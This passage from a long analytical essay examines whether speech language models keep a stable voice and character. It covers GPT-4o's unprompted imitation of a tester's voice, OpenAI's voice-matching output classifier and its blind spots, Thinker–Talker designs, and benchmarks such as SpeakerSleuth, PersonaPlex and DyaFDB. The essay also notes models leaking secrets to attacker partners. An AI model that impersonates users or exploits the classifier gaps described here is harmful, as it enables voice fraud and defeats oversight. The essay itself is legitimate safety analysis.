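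This would favour the thin-mask view, but nobody has tested it. A simpler possibility is that the post-training data contained few malformed turns, so the model had little practice with them. Even firmly established trained behaviour can fail in unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions while the model was speaking made GPT-4o's safety training less reliable. If so, bad audio can affect the assistant's behaviour as well as its voice, and the voice slips may be part of a more general weakness.

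### A voice sample in the system message

OpenAI's first safeguard was part of post-training. The system message contained a voice recording, and in all of the post-training audio data, the target answer was in that voice. An answer with the right words in another voice would therefore have matched the target poorly. The recordings came from preset voices that OpenAI had made with actors, and users could not replace them with their own.

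Moshi had only one voice, so it needed no such recording. GPT-4o had several voices and used the sample to determine which one to speak in. The sample is a voice prompt, like the one MiMo-Audio's chat template allows.

The training could have taught GPT-4o to speak in whatever voice the system message contains, or it could have taught the model only the actors' voices, with the sample acting as a label that picks one of them. The model would be able to imitate a stranger only in the first case. OpenAI did not report the obvious test, which is to put a stranger's voice in the system message and see whether the model adopts it.

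OpenAI defines voice generation as making human-sounding synthetic speech, including from a short clip, and writes that Advanced Voice Mode makes use of "that ability". Post-training therefore probably hadn't tried to remove imitation, because the assistant needed it to sound like its preset voice. Every conversation also put at least one other voice into the context, the user's, and the assistant may have slipped by copying the wrong recording.

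Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, similarly concluded at the time that the underlying model could evidently produce almost any voice and that OpenAI had locked this ability down. One successful imitation of one tester shows that the ability extends beyond the actors' voices, but not that it covers almost any voice. Willison also called the slip a bug that was "now fixed", whereas OpenAI described a remaining weakness in the model and a second safeguard that catches it.

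### The classifier that ends the conversation

The second safeguard is an output classifier, a separate program that checks GPT-4o's audio as the model produces it. The classifier compares the voice in the audio with the preset voice chosen for the conversation. If they don't match, the system blocks the output and the conversation ends.

This is a stricter check than the relative one that Défossez and colleagues applied to Moshi. OpenAI's classifier compares the audio with a fixed reference, so it can detect a change to any other speaker, as well as a conversation that begins in the wrong voice. But it checks only the voice. It would miss cases where the assistant lost a manner of speaking that the user had asked for, as GPT-4o did in later experiments, or spoke the user's next line in the preset voice.

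OpenAI reported the classifier's recall and precision over a conversation. Recall is the share of real mismatches it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

A recall of 1.0 means that the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation in OpenAI's internal tests, but OpenAI did not define "meaningful". The test material included speech in other preset voices, recordings of various people, and clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt. Only the last group contains the actual fault. The others may be easier to detect, since a clip entirely in the wrong voice gives the classifier more evidence than a switch in mid-sentence. OpenAI did not publish the size of any group. If 50 clips contained the fault and the classifier caught them all, the true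 miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how many of the test conversations contained a mismatch. Call that share π, the recall r, and the share of normal conversations that set off a false alarm f. Then

precision = π r / (π r + (1 − π) f)

A classifier with a precision of 0.96 can therefore raise many false alarms or very few. The table below shows this for three possible test sets, with a recall of 1. The last column is based on an illustrative assumption that one in 10,000 real conversations contains a slip.

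| Share of test conversations with a mismatch | False alarms among normal conversations | Precision in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 19% |

If half the test conversations contained a mismatch, the classifier would wrongly end about one normal conversation in 24. OpenAI is unlikely to have accepted that rate in a popular product, so either the test set contained fewer mismatches or the system worked differently in practice. In any of these cases, most alarms in real use would be false, even though 96% of the alarms in the test were correct.

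These figures don't measure how often GPT-4o uses the wrong voice. OpenAI chose how many mismatches to put in the test set, and the 1 in 10,000 figure is invented. Estimating the real rate would require the number of conversations in ordinary use, the number of alarms in them, and a check of which alarms were correct.

The difference in precision between English and other languages also doesn't measure how often the voice slips. heise reported that the risk was higher in languages other than English, but OpenAI's warning was that the system may cut off more non-English conversations than it needs to. If the two test sets had the same share of mismatches, a precision of 0.95 in other languages, compared with 0.96 in English, would mean about a quarter more false alarms.

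### How much the slips reveal about the model

The slips show that GPT-4o could still imitate an unfamiliar speaker after post-training. This rules out the strongest form of the stable-identity view, on which post-training leaves a model with only the assistant's voice. It doesn't rule out a moderate form, because a model that can imitate others can still have a firm habit of speaking as itself. OpenAI's training method seems to have relied on the ability to imitate anyway. The recording is mainly useful for showing that the model could switch to the user's voice during the assistant's turn without being asked, even with a sample of the correct voice in its context, assuming the version that slipped already had one.

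The rarity of the slips is some evidence of a strong default. Over 100 people looked for faults for almost four months, and OpenAI still described the problem as rare. But "rare" could mean one conversation in a hundred or one in a million. Testers were also looking for many other problems, including violent content, misinformation and copyright violations, and their exploratory work was not designed to measure a rate.

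The recording slightly favours the thin-mask view in one respect, because the model kept speaking in the tester's voice instead of correcting itself at once. This is what would happen if a slip became part of the context and the model then continued it. The Decoder described the imitation as brief. OpenAI did not report how long the slips lasted or whether the preset voice ever came back, and it may have picked this recording because it was so striking.

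Users of the released product can't find out whether GPT-4o would have recovered a second after a slip, because the classifier ends the conversation at the first mismatch. The classifier also hides most slips from users. Someone who has talked to ChatGPT every day for a year and always heard the same voice has good evidence that the whole system keeps its voice, but much weaker evidence that the model does. A model that slipped once in a thousand conversations would sound almost the same as one that never slipped, apart from a few calls that ended suddenly. Tangermann quotes Willison making a similar point, that users would not be able to trick the system into using an unapproved voice because OpenAI had "a really robust brute force protection" against it.

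OpenAI could separate the two with data it probably has. It could run GPT-4o without the classifier on recordings with coughs, inaudible messages and sentences cut in half, then compute the speaker similarity of each second of output to the preset voice and to the user's voice. Comparing the results with those from clean, complete turns would show how much the malformed turns matter.

The card has better evidence on character than on voice. OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o with many different user voices so that it would behave the same whoever was talking. OpenAI tested the model with 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries, keeping the assistant's own voice fixed, and found that it followed its safety rules equally consistently with all of them. Refusals learned in text also carried over to speech. In the web version of the card, 99% of text answers and 100% of spoken ones were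 not unsafe; the PDF has 95% and 93%. So the assistant's conduct seems fairly stable across users and between writing and speech. However, OpenAI scored these tests from the words alone, so a refusal spoken in the user's own voice would have passed.

### OpenAI's later voice models

Advanced Voice Mode remained on a model from GPT-4o's generation until OpenAI replaced it in July 2026 (Willison, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI released newer speech models to developers and published less about how it keeps their voices consistent. *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (OpenAI, 2025) lists preset voices as a protection against impersonation, along with classifiers that can halt a conversation over harmful content. The safety passage in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (OpenAI, 2026), which introduces GPT-Realtime-2, mentions the classifiers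 but not the preset voices. Neither announcement mentions a check that the output matches the chosen voice. OpenAI may well have kept one, since product announcements don't list every safeguard, but outsiders can't tell how much of these products' stability comes from the models themselves.

Some developers have reported on internet forums that an assistant's voice changed during a conversation, but these reports are anecdotes and the causes are unknown. The model may have failed to keep its voice, but the company may also have updated it, the developer's software may have changed a setting, or a poor connection may have distorted the sound. The speed setting in OpenAI's system, for example, changes only the playback, not how the model speaks. A report would be more useful if it included the recording, the settings and the exact model version, so that others could try to reproduce the change.

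OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) confirms some related faults. It gives developers instructions to stop a model from accidentally switching language, which can happen in noisy surroundings, from replying to silence or stray sounds, and from producing unintended humming, background music or rhythmic noises. A speech model might be expected to learn such sounds from all kinds of recordings, but not from clean speech. They suggest that the model retains more from pretraining than other people's voices, although the guide's remedy is only a line or two in the system prompt, which implies that the default is fairly easy to reinforce.

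GPT-Live, the replacement for Advanced Voice Mode, is a full-duplex model like Moshi, so it no longer has to wait for the end of a turn. This may remove one of the conditions associated with the GPT-4o slips. GPT-Live has nine predefined voices. OpenAI says it also has safeguards to stop it from imitating a real person, but does not describe how they work.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that red teamers tested the model with system-level safeguards switched off, beginning with a version that had received no safety training. OpenAI found the model "policy-compliant by default" in areas including voice cloning and impersonation. This is the best published sign that one of OpenAI's models keeps to its default voice without a classifier.

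It is still a single phrase with no numbers to support it. The red teamers were probably asking the model to impersonate people, and a model that declines such requests might still start copying the user's voice after a cough. A version without safety training is also not a base model, and it may already have learned to speak in the predefined voices. The card's tables compare GPT-Live with its predecessor on topics such as self-harm, illicit behaviour and emotional reliance, but none measures whether the voice stayed the same.

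OpenAI has also turned imitation into a feature. Its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (September 2026) invites developers to apply for custom voices. OpenAI asks for a voice sample of 10 to 60 seconds and a second recording of the same person reading a consent statement. The service rejects the request if the two speakers don't match. Developers must choose the voice when a session begins and cannot change it during that session. In 2024, OpenAI had cited the ability to upload someone's voice as an example of what could lead to fraud. The protection now depends much more on who may supply a sample than on whether the model can copy it.

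The instructions also indicate that voice and manner are partly separate in GPT-Live. OpenAI tells customers that the model will copy everything in a sample, including its tone, rhythm, pauses and habits. Yet a developer who wants a custom voice to have an Irish accent must also write "Speak Irish English" in the session's instructions. For voices made from a written description instead of a recording, OpenAI recommends repeating the description there. Without these additions, a developer could apparently get the right timbre with the wrong accent, and a classifier that only checks the speaker might not flag the error.

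## Systems in which one part chooses the words and another produces the voice

Many assistants, unlike Moshi and GPT-4o, use one part to write the reply and another to speak it. The assistant's character then depends mainly on the first part and its voice mainly on the second, so either can change without the other.

### Three designs

The simplest of these systems is a cascade of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a text model writes an answer, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud. The text model never receives or produces sound. Gong (2026), in *MiniMind-O Technical Report*, calls this the usual way to build a voice assistant, but objects that it makes errors in pronunciation, timing or speaker control hard to trace.

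In *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team introduced a system that connects the two parts more closely. A language model called the Thinker takes in text, sound and images and writes the reply. A second model, the Talker, receives the text along with some of the Thinker's internal activity and produces audio tokens. The Talker is usually much smaller. In Qwen3-Omni, for example, the Thinker has 30 billion parameters and the Talker has 3 billion.

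| Design | What the speaking part receives | What sets the timbre | How the voice might change unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Text | The synthesiser's speaker setting | The synthesiser fails to keep to its setting |
| Thinker and Talker | Text and internal vectors from the Thinker | The Talker's training or a voice prompt | The text or the user's audio influences the Talker |
| Single network | The whole context | The network's own prediction | The network predicts another speaker |

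*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compared cascades with end-to-end models, and classed Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni as end-to-end. The task was to translate speech, ideally in the original speaker's voice. Cascades preserved the speaker's voice better, while end-to-end models sounded more natural. The best and worst systems differed by more than 30% on these two qualities but by only a few points on translation accuracy.

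This suggests that a dedicated synthesiser is good at keeping to a given voice. However, the end-to-end models ran in their standard mode and may have used their preset voices, which would lower their scores even if they could copy the speaker. The researchers also point out that their human evaluation used clips of up to 30 seconds, so it could not show whether a voice drifts over a longer recording.

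### One reply through the Thinker and Talker

Suppose a user asks aloud whether it will rain, and the assistant answers, "Yes, take an umbrella." Qwen2.5-Omni produces this reply as follows.

1. An encoder turns the user's speech into one vector for every 40 milliseconds, and the Thinker reads these vectors along with the rest of the conversation.
2. The Thinker chooses the first text token, "Yes". It will choose all the other words in the same way.
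3. The Thinker passes this token to the Talker, together with a hidden state, which is a vector of the Thinker's internal activity at that point.
4. The Talker predicts audio tokens for the word. Speaker information enters here, because the Talker's last stage of training taught it to speak in particular voices.
5. A decoder turns the audio tokens into sound, block by block, while the Thinker is still writing.

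The Talker needs both the token and the hidden state. When it starts to say "Yes", the rest of the sentence hasn't been generated yet, but the hidden state already carries information about the tone of the reply. The token identifies which word to say. The hidden state alone would be ambiguous because it mostly represents meaning, and two words that sound different can have very similar hidden states.

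The Talker has its own version of pretraining and post-training. It first learned to continue speech from a large collection of dialogues. The Qwen team then used preference tuning to reduce mispronunciations and misplaced pauses, and finally fine-tuned it on chosen speakers. Whether the assistant has a stable identity therefore depends on whether the Talker's fine-tuning gave it a consistent voice and whether the Thinker's post-training gave it a consistent character.

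The connection between the two parts has changed in later versions. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a Talker that receives the text itself instead of the Thinker's hidden states for text. It also receives the Thinker's vectors for sound and images, partly because it needs the sound to preserve a speaker's timbre and rhythm when it translates their speech.

The Talker therefore receives information about the user's voice and is sometimes supposed to copy it, so it could also copy the user by mistake. This may help explain why a voice added to Qwen3-Omni shifted when the questions were spoken, although it did not move towards the user's voice.

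Qwen3-Omni also allows separate system prompts for the two parts, one for the style of the answers and one for the style of the speech. Other programs can intervene between the parts, such as a safety filter that replaces the Thinker's text before the Talker reads it. The user would hear the same voice throughout, even though two different programs had chosen the words.

In *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the Talker's system prompt specifies the voice. The prompt can contain a written description, codec tokens from a recording, or both, and users can supply a sample of a voice to copy. The voice is a setting, as it is in MiMo-Audio, but here it belongs to the Talker, which doesn't choose the words.

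### MiniMind-O, an open example

Gong, an independent researcher, released MiniMind-O in May 2026 with its code, weights and main training datasets. It has about 115 million parameters, and a full training cycle takes less than four hours on four consumer graphics cards. Its small size and open release make it easy to see where the voice comes from.

The Thinker has eight layers and the Talker has four. The Talker reads the Thinker's activity from a middle layer, because earlier layers have too little context and the last layer is too specialised in choosing the next text token. Gong gives the example of the Chinese character 地, which is pronounced "de" or "di" depending on the sentence. A middle layer can contain enough information about the surrounding sentence to determine the pronunciation.

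The Talker produces codes for Mimi, the codec that Moshi uses, and two inputs set its voice:

- **Reference codes** are the Mimi codes of a recording of the desired speaker, placed just before the reply. The training objective ignored errors on these codes, so the Talker learned to use them as a prompt rather than to reproduce them.
- **A speaker vector** of 192 numbers comes from a speaker-verification model called CAM++. It occupies one position before the reference codes.

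Changing the voice requires replacing only these two inputs. Both are in the audio stream, which only the Talker receives. The Thinker therefore has no information about which voice will be used, so the choice of voice cannot affect the text it generates.

MiniMind-O has a standard version and a mixture-of-experts version, which has more parameters in total but uses about as many for each token. Gong measured speaker similarity for five voices supplied with the model and seven that were not in its training data.

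| Voices | Standard version | Mixture-of-experts version |
|---|---|---|
| Five seen voices | 0.647 | 0.627 |
| Seven unseen voices | 0.565 | 0.570 |
| All twelve | 0.600 | 0.594 |

Unseen voices scored lower on average than seen ones, but scores varied more from voice to voice than between the two groups. In the standard version, seen voices ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 and unseen ones from 0.43 to 0.72. The lowest scores usually coincided with poor audio, so some may reflect a general failure to produce clean speech.

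The scores may also overstate the system's performance, because CAM++ produced both the speaker vector and the scores. An earlier version that used only reference codes scored 0.615 for seen voices and 0.531 for unseen ones. Adding the vector may have improved the voice, or it may have trained the Talker to match the features that CAM++ measures. Scoring the output with a second verification model would help distinguish these explanations.

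Gong's test measures how closely the replies match a reference, but not whether the voice stays the same throughout a conversation. The design should help keep the voice the same, because the reference codes come just before the reply. A long conversation pushes Moshi's opening words out of the context, but it cannot push out these codes.

The Talker's speech doesn't always match the Thinker's text. Gong transcribed the speech and compared it with the text, and about 9% of the characters differed. Some of these differences come from the transcription. In a set of 20 English questions, one answer about the speed of light accounted for almost three quarters of the total error, and Gong attributes such cases mainly to numbers that the recogniser spelled out as words. But halving the Talker's width raised the error rate to 28%, so the Talker needs considerable capacity of its own even when the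 Thinker has chosen the words.

### A steady voice with a changing character

Bayes' rule shows how little a steady voice reveals about character when the speaker input is fixed. Let D mean that the character has drifted and V that the voice has stayed the same:

P(D | V) / P(not D | V) = [P(V | D) / P(V | not D)] × [P(D) / P(not D)]

In a cascade with a reliable synthesiser, the voice is equally likely to stay the same whether or not the text model has drifted. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so hearing the familiar voice does not change the odds of drift. In a single network, the ratio could be below 1, because a model that has begun to predict another speaker may change voice and character together. A steady voice would then be some evidence of a steady character, though perhaps not much.

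The Thinker is a likely place for drift. The Qwen team built Qwen3-Omni's Thinker from a Qwen3 text model, and Lu and colleagues found drift in another model of that family. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) lists "persona drift" as a problem of long conversations, along with unintended changes of language and a decline in following instructions. The team responded by training the Thinker with reinforcement learning that rewarded, among other things, keeping a stable persona. Its description of this training doesn't include how often the persona drifted before or afterwards, but the decision to train the Thinker suggests that the team considers drift a problem of the part that chooses the words.

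*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation that used separate systems for the words and the voice. A small Llama model continued Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* endlessly from its own output, with its activations steered between calm and storm. A synthesiser read most of the text in a clone of the artist's voice, made from a single recording. In test runs of the steering method, another language model judged 58% of the passages degenerate. Some introduced new characters under twin moons, and one dropped the story to refuse a request and recommend a crisis hotline.

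The same cloned voice could have read all of this. The voice changed with the text only because Wei and colleagues gave the degenerate passages to a different synthesiser, partly so that the audience would hear the change. They did not measure how steady either voice was.

The separation is less complete in a Thinker and Talker system, because the Talker adapts its rhythm, loudness and emotion to the conversation. If the Thinker becomes gloomy, the voice may well sound gloomy too. The words can also affect timbre. When training Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker, the Qwen team tried to keep it from associating particular voices with rare patterns of text. Without such measures, an assistant that started to talk like a pirate might also start to sound like one of the few people in the training data who talked that way. A change of voice could then be a sign of a change in character, but an unchanged voice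 would still be weak evidence that the character was stable.

### What the language part hears

If the Thinker could detect a change of speaker, it might at least be able to detect a fault in its own system's voice. *SpeakerSleuth* tests this ability in twelve audio-language models, using other people's voices. The models include Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, and because they answer in text, the test measures what their Thinkers can do.

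The benchmark contains 606 dialogues from television and film, business meetings, everyday conversations and synthetic speech. Each has three versions. In the first, all five turns of the chosen speaker are genuine. In the other two, a voice-conversion program has changed one turn to a voice of the opposite gender or to a similar voice. The model hears the five turns and a reference recording of the speaker, and must decide whether the voice is consistent. The overall score gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent dialogues:

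balanced accuracy = ½ · [A₁ + (A₂ + A₃) / 2]

A₁ is the accuracy on unchanged dialogues, and A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies on dialogues with each of the two kinds of change. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. In a separate task, the model hears three candidates for a missing turn and picks the one that best matches the speaker, so guessing would score 33%.

| Judge | Unchanged | Opposite gender | Similar voice | Balanced accuracy | Picking the best match |
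|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.6% | 39.3% | 64.7% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 29.9% | 14.0% | 55.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o (audio) | 72.9% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 52.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 32.0% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 51.5% | 42.7% |
| WavLM verification model, comparing pairs | 91.8% | 38.4% | 37.7% | 64.9% | 93.2% |

Qwen2.5-Omni seems to detect most voice changes, but it also reported a change in 68% of the dialogues that had none. Qwen3-Omni has the opposite bias and missed 70% of the switches between a man's and a woman's voice. It did much better at picking the best match, so it can detect differences between voices that it fails to use in a yes-or-no judgement. Similarly, the verification model compares voices very well but detects changes poorly when it uses a fixed cut-off.

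Adding the other speakers' lines as text reduced Qwen3-Omni's success at noticing a change of gender from 29.9% to 8.6%, and GPT-4o's from 32.8% to 6.3%. Most models judged the speaker to be consistent if the conversation made sense. This matters for assistants because a Thinker normally has the text of the conversation in its context.

Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder may be partly responsible, because about 90% of the data the Qwen team trained it on was for speech recognition, which rewards identifying the words regardless of who says them. The encoder must still keep some information about the voice, because without it the model would have picked the best match only a third of the time.

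A Thinker would therefore be poorly suited to catching its Talker's errors. It may not even receive the Talker's output, since the Qwen team describes information passing from the Thinker to the Talker but not back. A separate program that compares the output with a reference, as OpenAI's classifier does, is better suited to detecting a change of voice.

### Speaker traits inside the codec

The codec that produces the final sound must preserve much more information about the speaker than a speech recogniser needs. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found and altered some of this information in five codecs, including Mimi and one from the Qwen team.

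They trained a sparse autoencoder to break each frame of a codec's representation into separate features. To find the features connected with gender, for example, they counted how often each one was active in recordings of women (r₁) and men (r₂) and computed

s = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂ + c)

The constant c keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The researchers took the 30 features most typical of each group. Wherever these features were active in a recording, the researchers suppressed those typical of the speaker's own group and set those typical of the other group to a chosen strength. They then decoded the result into sound and used classifiers to estimate the speaker's traits.

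Gender changed most reliably. Setting the selected features to zero made women's recordings sound much less female to the classifier in all five codecs. Stronger changes in the other direction made men's recordings sound almost certainly female in three codecs, including Mimi. Changing randomly chosen features in Mimi had little effect. Age was harder to control. Older speakers could be made to sound younger in every codec, but the most successful attempt to make young speakers sound older reached an estimated age of 52, short of the target group's range of over 60. North American and British accents could be shifted towards each other, but shifting a North American accent towards a South Asian one had only a modest effect.

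These changes generally made the words harder to recognise and lowered the estimated sound quality, so the features don't cleanly separate the speaker from the speech. The features also correspond to traits shared by many people, and nobody has shown with this method that a codec has a feature for one individual's voice. But the experiment shows that a system can alter the apparent speaker, and even the accent, after the language part has chosen the words. In a Thinker and Talker system, such a change would leave the Thinker's words the same, and the Thinker would have no record of it.

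### Recognising one's own voice

A brief search found no published test of whether a speech model recognises its own voice. *SpeakerSleuth* is the closest, but it tests models on other speakers' voices. Moshi learned to ignore its own delayed speech through training with echo, but it could do this by recognising the words rather than the voice.

Researchers could easily adapt the best-match task by playing an assistant three recordings of a sentence it had never said, one of them in its own voice, and asking which voice was its own. They could then change its voice prompt and repeat the test. If the assistant still chose the old voice, training would probably have taught it a lasting association between itself and that voice. If it chose the voice in the new prompt, it would be relying on its current context.

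MiniMind-O is expected to do no better than guessing, because its Thinker never receives the speaker information. A single network such as Moshi has the assistant's own audio in its context, so it at least has the information it would need to pass the test.

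## PersonaPlex: voice and role set by separate prompts

A February 2026 NVIDIA paper describes PersonaPlex, a speech model that starts from Moshi's weights but replaces Moshi's fixed voice and role with two prompts, a recording for the voice and a written description for the role. A Thinker and Talker system can send these settings to separate models. PersonaPlex gives both to one network, so a new voice could in principle change what the assistant says.

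### The combined prompt

PersonaPlex keeps Moshi's three streams: the user's audio, the assistant's audio and the assistant's text. Before a conversation starts, the software fills them with a prompt in two segments:

1. **Voice.** A short recording of the desired speaker goes into the assistant's audio stream, and the text stream holds only padding.
2. **Role.** The written description goes into the assistant's text stream, and the assistant's audio stream is silent.

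Throughout the prompt, the user's stream carries a steady 440 Hz tone, and special markers separate the prompt from the dialogue. *PersonaPlex* reports that the order of the prompt segments made no difference to performance. The training loss excluded errors on the prompt, just as MiniMind-O's excluded errors on its reference codes.

The voice prompt relies on continuation. The recording replaces the assistant's own earlier speech, so the network processes it as if the assistant had already been talking in that voice. AudioLM, a base model, could continue in a stranger's voice from such a recording alone.

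Roy, Raiman and colleagues write in *NVIDIA PersonaPlex* that the recorded voice prompt captures speaking style and rhythm as well as timbre. In one of their examples, a call to a bank, it also controls the accent. The voice prompt therefore sets the voice and part of the speaker's manner, while the text prompt sets the character.

### Training on synthetic dialogues

Two language models generated the training conversations. For customer service, they generated a type of business, such as a bank or restaurant, then a situation, such as a refund, and finally a dialogue with a matching role description. The description usually gives the employee's name, the company and the facts needed for the call. In one, Owen Foster works for a restaurant called Jerusalem Shakshuka, which sells its classic dish for $9.50 and has no combo offers. The customer service set contains 105,410 conversations, or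 1,840 hours of speech.

In another 39,322 conversations (410 hours), a general assistant answered two questions. All had the same role prompt, which began "You are a wise and friendly teacher", but the assistant's voice varied. NVIDIA drew the voices for all the synthetic dialogues from a collection of about 26,000 recordings and reserved 2,630 for testing. Training on the same role in many voices should have taught the network that the voice is little help in predicting what the assistant will say.

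The version that NVIDIA released was also trained on 7,303 real telephone calls from the Fisher collection, which Kyutai had used to teach Moshi turn-taking. The calls had no role descriptions, so a language model wrote them based on what the callers said. One describes a teacher who has lived in California for 21 years and dislikes meetings. Each of these descriptions is paired with the voice of the person it describes, so the network could have learned some association between voice and character from these calls, even though the two were paired at random elsewhere in the data.

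According to Roy and colleagues, the finished model combines the speech patterns of the Fisher callers with an ability to follow roles, which it learned from the synthetic dialogues. If so, a model's way of speaking and its character can come from different training data. They do not report a comparison that isolates the effect of each source.

### Speaker similarity and role scores

NVIDIA used a speaker-verification model based on WavLM to measure how closely the assistant's speech matched the voice prompt. To test roles, NVIDIA wrote seven questions for each of 50 customer-service jobs and had GPT-4o grade the answers out of 5.

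| Model | Similarity to the voice prompt | Average role score |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.57 | 4.48 |
| Gemini Live | 0.00 | 4.73 |
| Freeze-Omni | 0.05 | 4.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.07 | 2.76 |
| Moshi | 0.10 | 1.75 |

The similarity scores show that PersonaPlex adopts the voice it is given. They can't be used to rank the five models at copying voices, because the other four speak in fixed voices and their scores near zero are what any two unrelated speakers might get. PersonaPlex's score of 0.57 is harder to judge, since NVIDIA gives no score for two real recordings of the same person.

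The released version scores 0.65. *PersonaPlex* attributes the improvement to a text-to-speech system that keeps each speaker's voice more consistent in the training dialogues. This makes it more plausible that flaws in synthetic training speech also contributed to MiMo-Audio's breaks in timbre. However, NVIDIA also changed the voices and added the Fisher calls, so the text-to-speech system may not account for all of the improvement.

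In one of the role tests, the assistant plays Brody Murphy, a health insurance employee whose role description includes a customer's social security number. The user asks him to confirm a number with one wrong digit. In other questions, the user asks for something the company cannot do, insults the whole idea of insurance, or asks about appliance repairs. Moshi's low score is unsurprising, because it was never trained to use such a description and has no other source of information about its employer. Each question is tested separately, so PersonaPlex's score of 4.48 shows that it can use its role description for one reply, but not that it can keep the role for a whole conversation.

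NVIDIA repeated the training with less data. A quarter of the dialogues, about 560 hours, gave a voice similarity of 0.54 and a role score of 4.20. Using all of them raised the role score by 0.28 but the similarity by only 0.03. The full training run took only six hours on eight graphics cards. Copying a voice therefore seems to need little new learning, probably because Moshi's pretraining had already taught the network to produce thousands of voices.

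### Other models with a replaceable voice or role

*F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, January 2026) describes a smaller controllable model, built on a text model with 1 billion parameters. A speaker embedding, computed from five seconds of speech, sets the voice. A text prompt sets the topic of the conversation, who speaks first, and how often the assistant should interrupt or make sounds of agreement. To prevent impersonation, the researchers limited the model to 52 synthetic voices.

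In F-Actor's evaluation, two copies of the model talked to each other. Their speech had a similarity of 0.54 to the requested voices, compared with 0.62 for the test dialogues and 0.35 when each voice was deliberately compared with the other speaker's embedding. Between the first and last segments of a conversation, the voice changed no more than it did in the test dialogues. The model followed its topic less well, scoring 2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for the original dialogues and 1.26 for a randomly chosen topic.

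In *CharDuplex*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a full-duplex model to play characters, first on 40,608 conversations with 70 characters, then through reinforcement learning with a simulated user that reacted to the model's responses. CharDuplex did better than PersonaPlex on all four measures of a role-playing test, including consistency of personality and of knowledge. So PersonaPlex's weaknesses in keeping a role, described below, are not inherent in full-duplex models.

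### Can PersonaPlex keep a role beside another model?

In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) introduced DyaFDB, a benchmark in which full-duplex models talk to each other. Their software sends each model's speech to its partner in 80-millisecond frames, so both can listen, talk and interrupt at any time. They recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations between PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat, pairing each model with the others and with a copy of itself. The four tasks were keeping a role, pooling information, competing for speaking time, and pursuing conflicting goals.

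In the role-adherence task, each model receives a description of the shared situation and a private role. In one version, the partner is engaging, meaning that it plays a role that fits the situation. For example, one model plays Maria, a doctor who has to examine a patient with a sore throat, and the partner plays the patient. In the other version, the partner has instructions to digress. For example, one model plays a cook rescuing a sauce, while the partner plays a neighbour who keeps returning to the story of an escaped dog.

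A language model, Claude Opus 5, read each transcript and judged whether the speech model had played its assigned role. The score is the share of conversations in which the answer was "yes" or "partly". These judgements matched the majority view of five human experts on 89.3% of a sample of 140 performances.

| Model | Engaging partner | Digressing partner | Median time to enter the role, engaging partner |
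|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.51 | 0.29 | 25–27 seconds with other models; over 60 seconds with a copy of itself |
| MiniCPM-o | 0.62 | 0.59 | 13–21 seconds |
| Raon | 0.68 | 0.83 | 9–11 seconds |

PersonaPlex spent much of the first half-minute on small talk. It mainly had trouble starting its role. Once it had started, it left the role in only 15.8% of conversations with a copy of itself. Raon started quickly but drifted out of its role in more than half of its conversations with its own copy. Because "partly" counts as success and includes such cases, Raon's higher score doesn't mean that it stayed in its role more consistently. When Kim and colleagues lengthened the conversations from 30 seconds to two minutes, PersonaPlex's score with an engaging partner rose from 0.46 to 0.56, while Raon's fell slightly.

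The small talk may come from the Fisher calls, which were chats between strangers. The shortest role description for these calls was "You enjoy having a good conversation." The DyaFDB roles also look quite different from those in NVIDIA's customer-service data, which could explain why a model that scored 4.48 out of 5 as a service agent often failed to play a doctor.

Raon's improvement with a digressing partner is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues interpret it as the model holding its role more firmly when the partner goes off topic. They also point out that a model can keep its role by ignoring its partner, which would also raise the score. The two versions used different scenarios, so easier roles may account for some of the change.

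### How much the partner matters

Kim and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in role adherence comes from the model and how much from its partner. Let x(m, p) be the score of model m beside partner p, let x̄(m) be that model's average over its three partners, and let μ be the average of all nine scores. The model's share is

η² = 3 · Σₘ (x̄(m) − μ)² / Σₘ,ₚ (x(m, p) − μ)²

The share was 0.78 with engaging partners and 0.96 with digressing ones. Role adherence was the only task where the score depended mostly on the model. By contrast, the same model gave away a secret in 39% of conversations with one attacker and 63% with another.

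Kim and colleagues did the calculation separately for engaging and digressing partners, so the result shows only that the choice of partner model matters little when the partner's instructions stay the same. When the partner's behaviour changed, PersonaPlex's score dropped sharply, by 0.22. The model's share would also have been smaller if the three models had been more alike.

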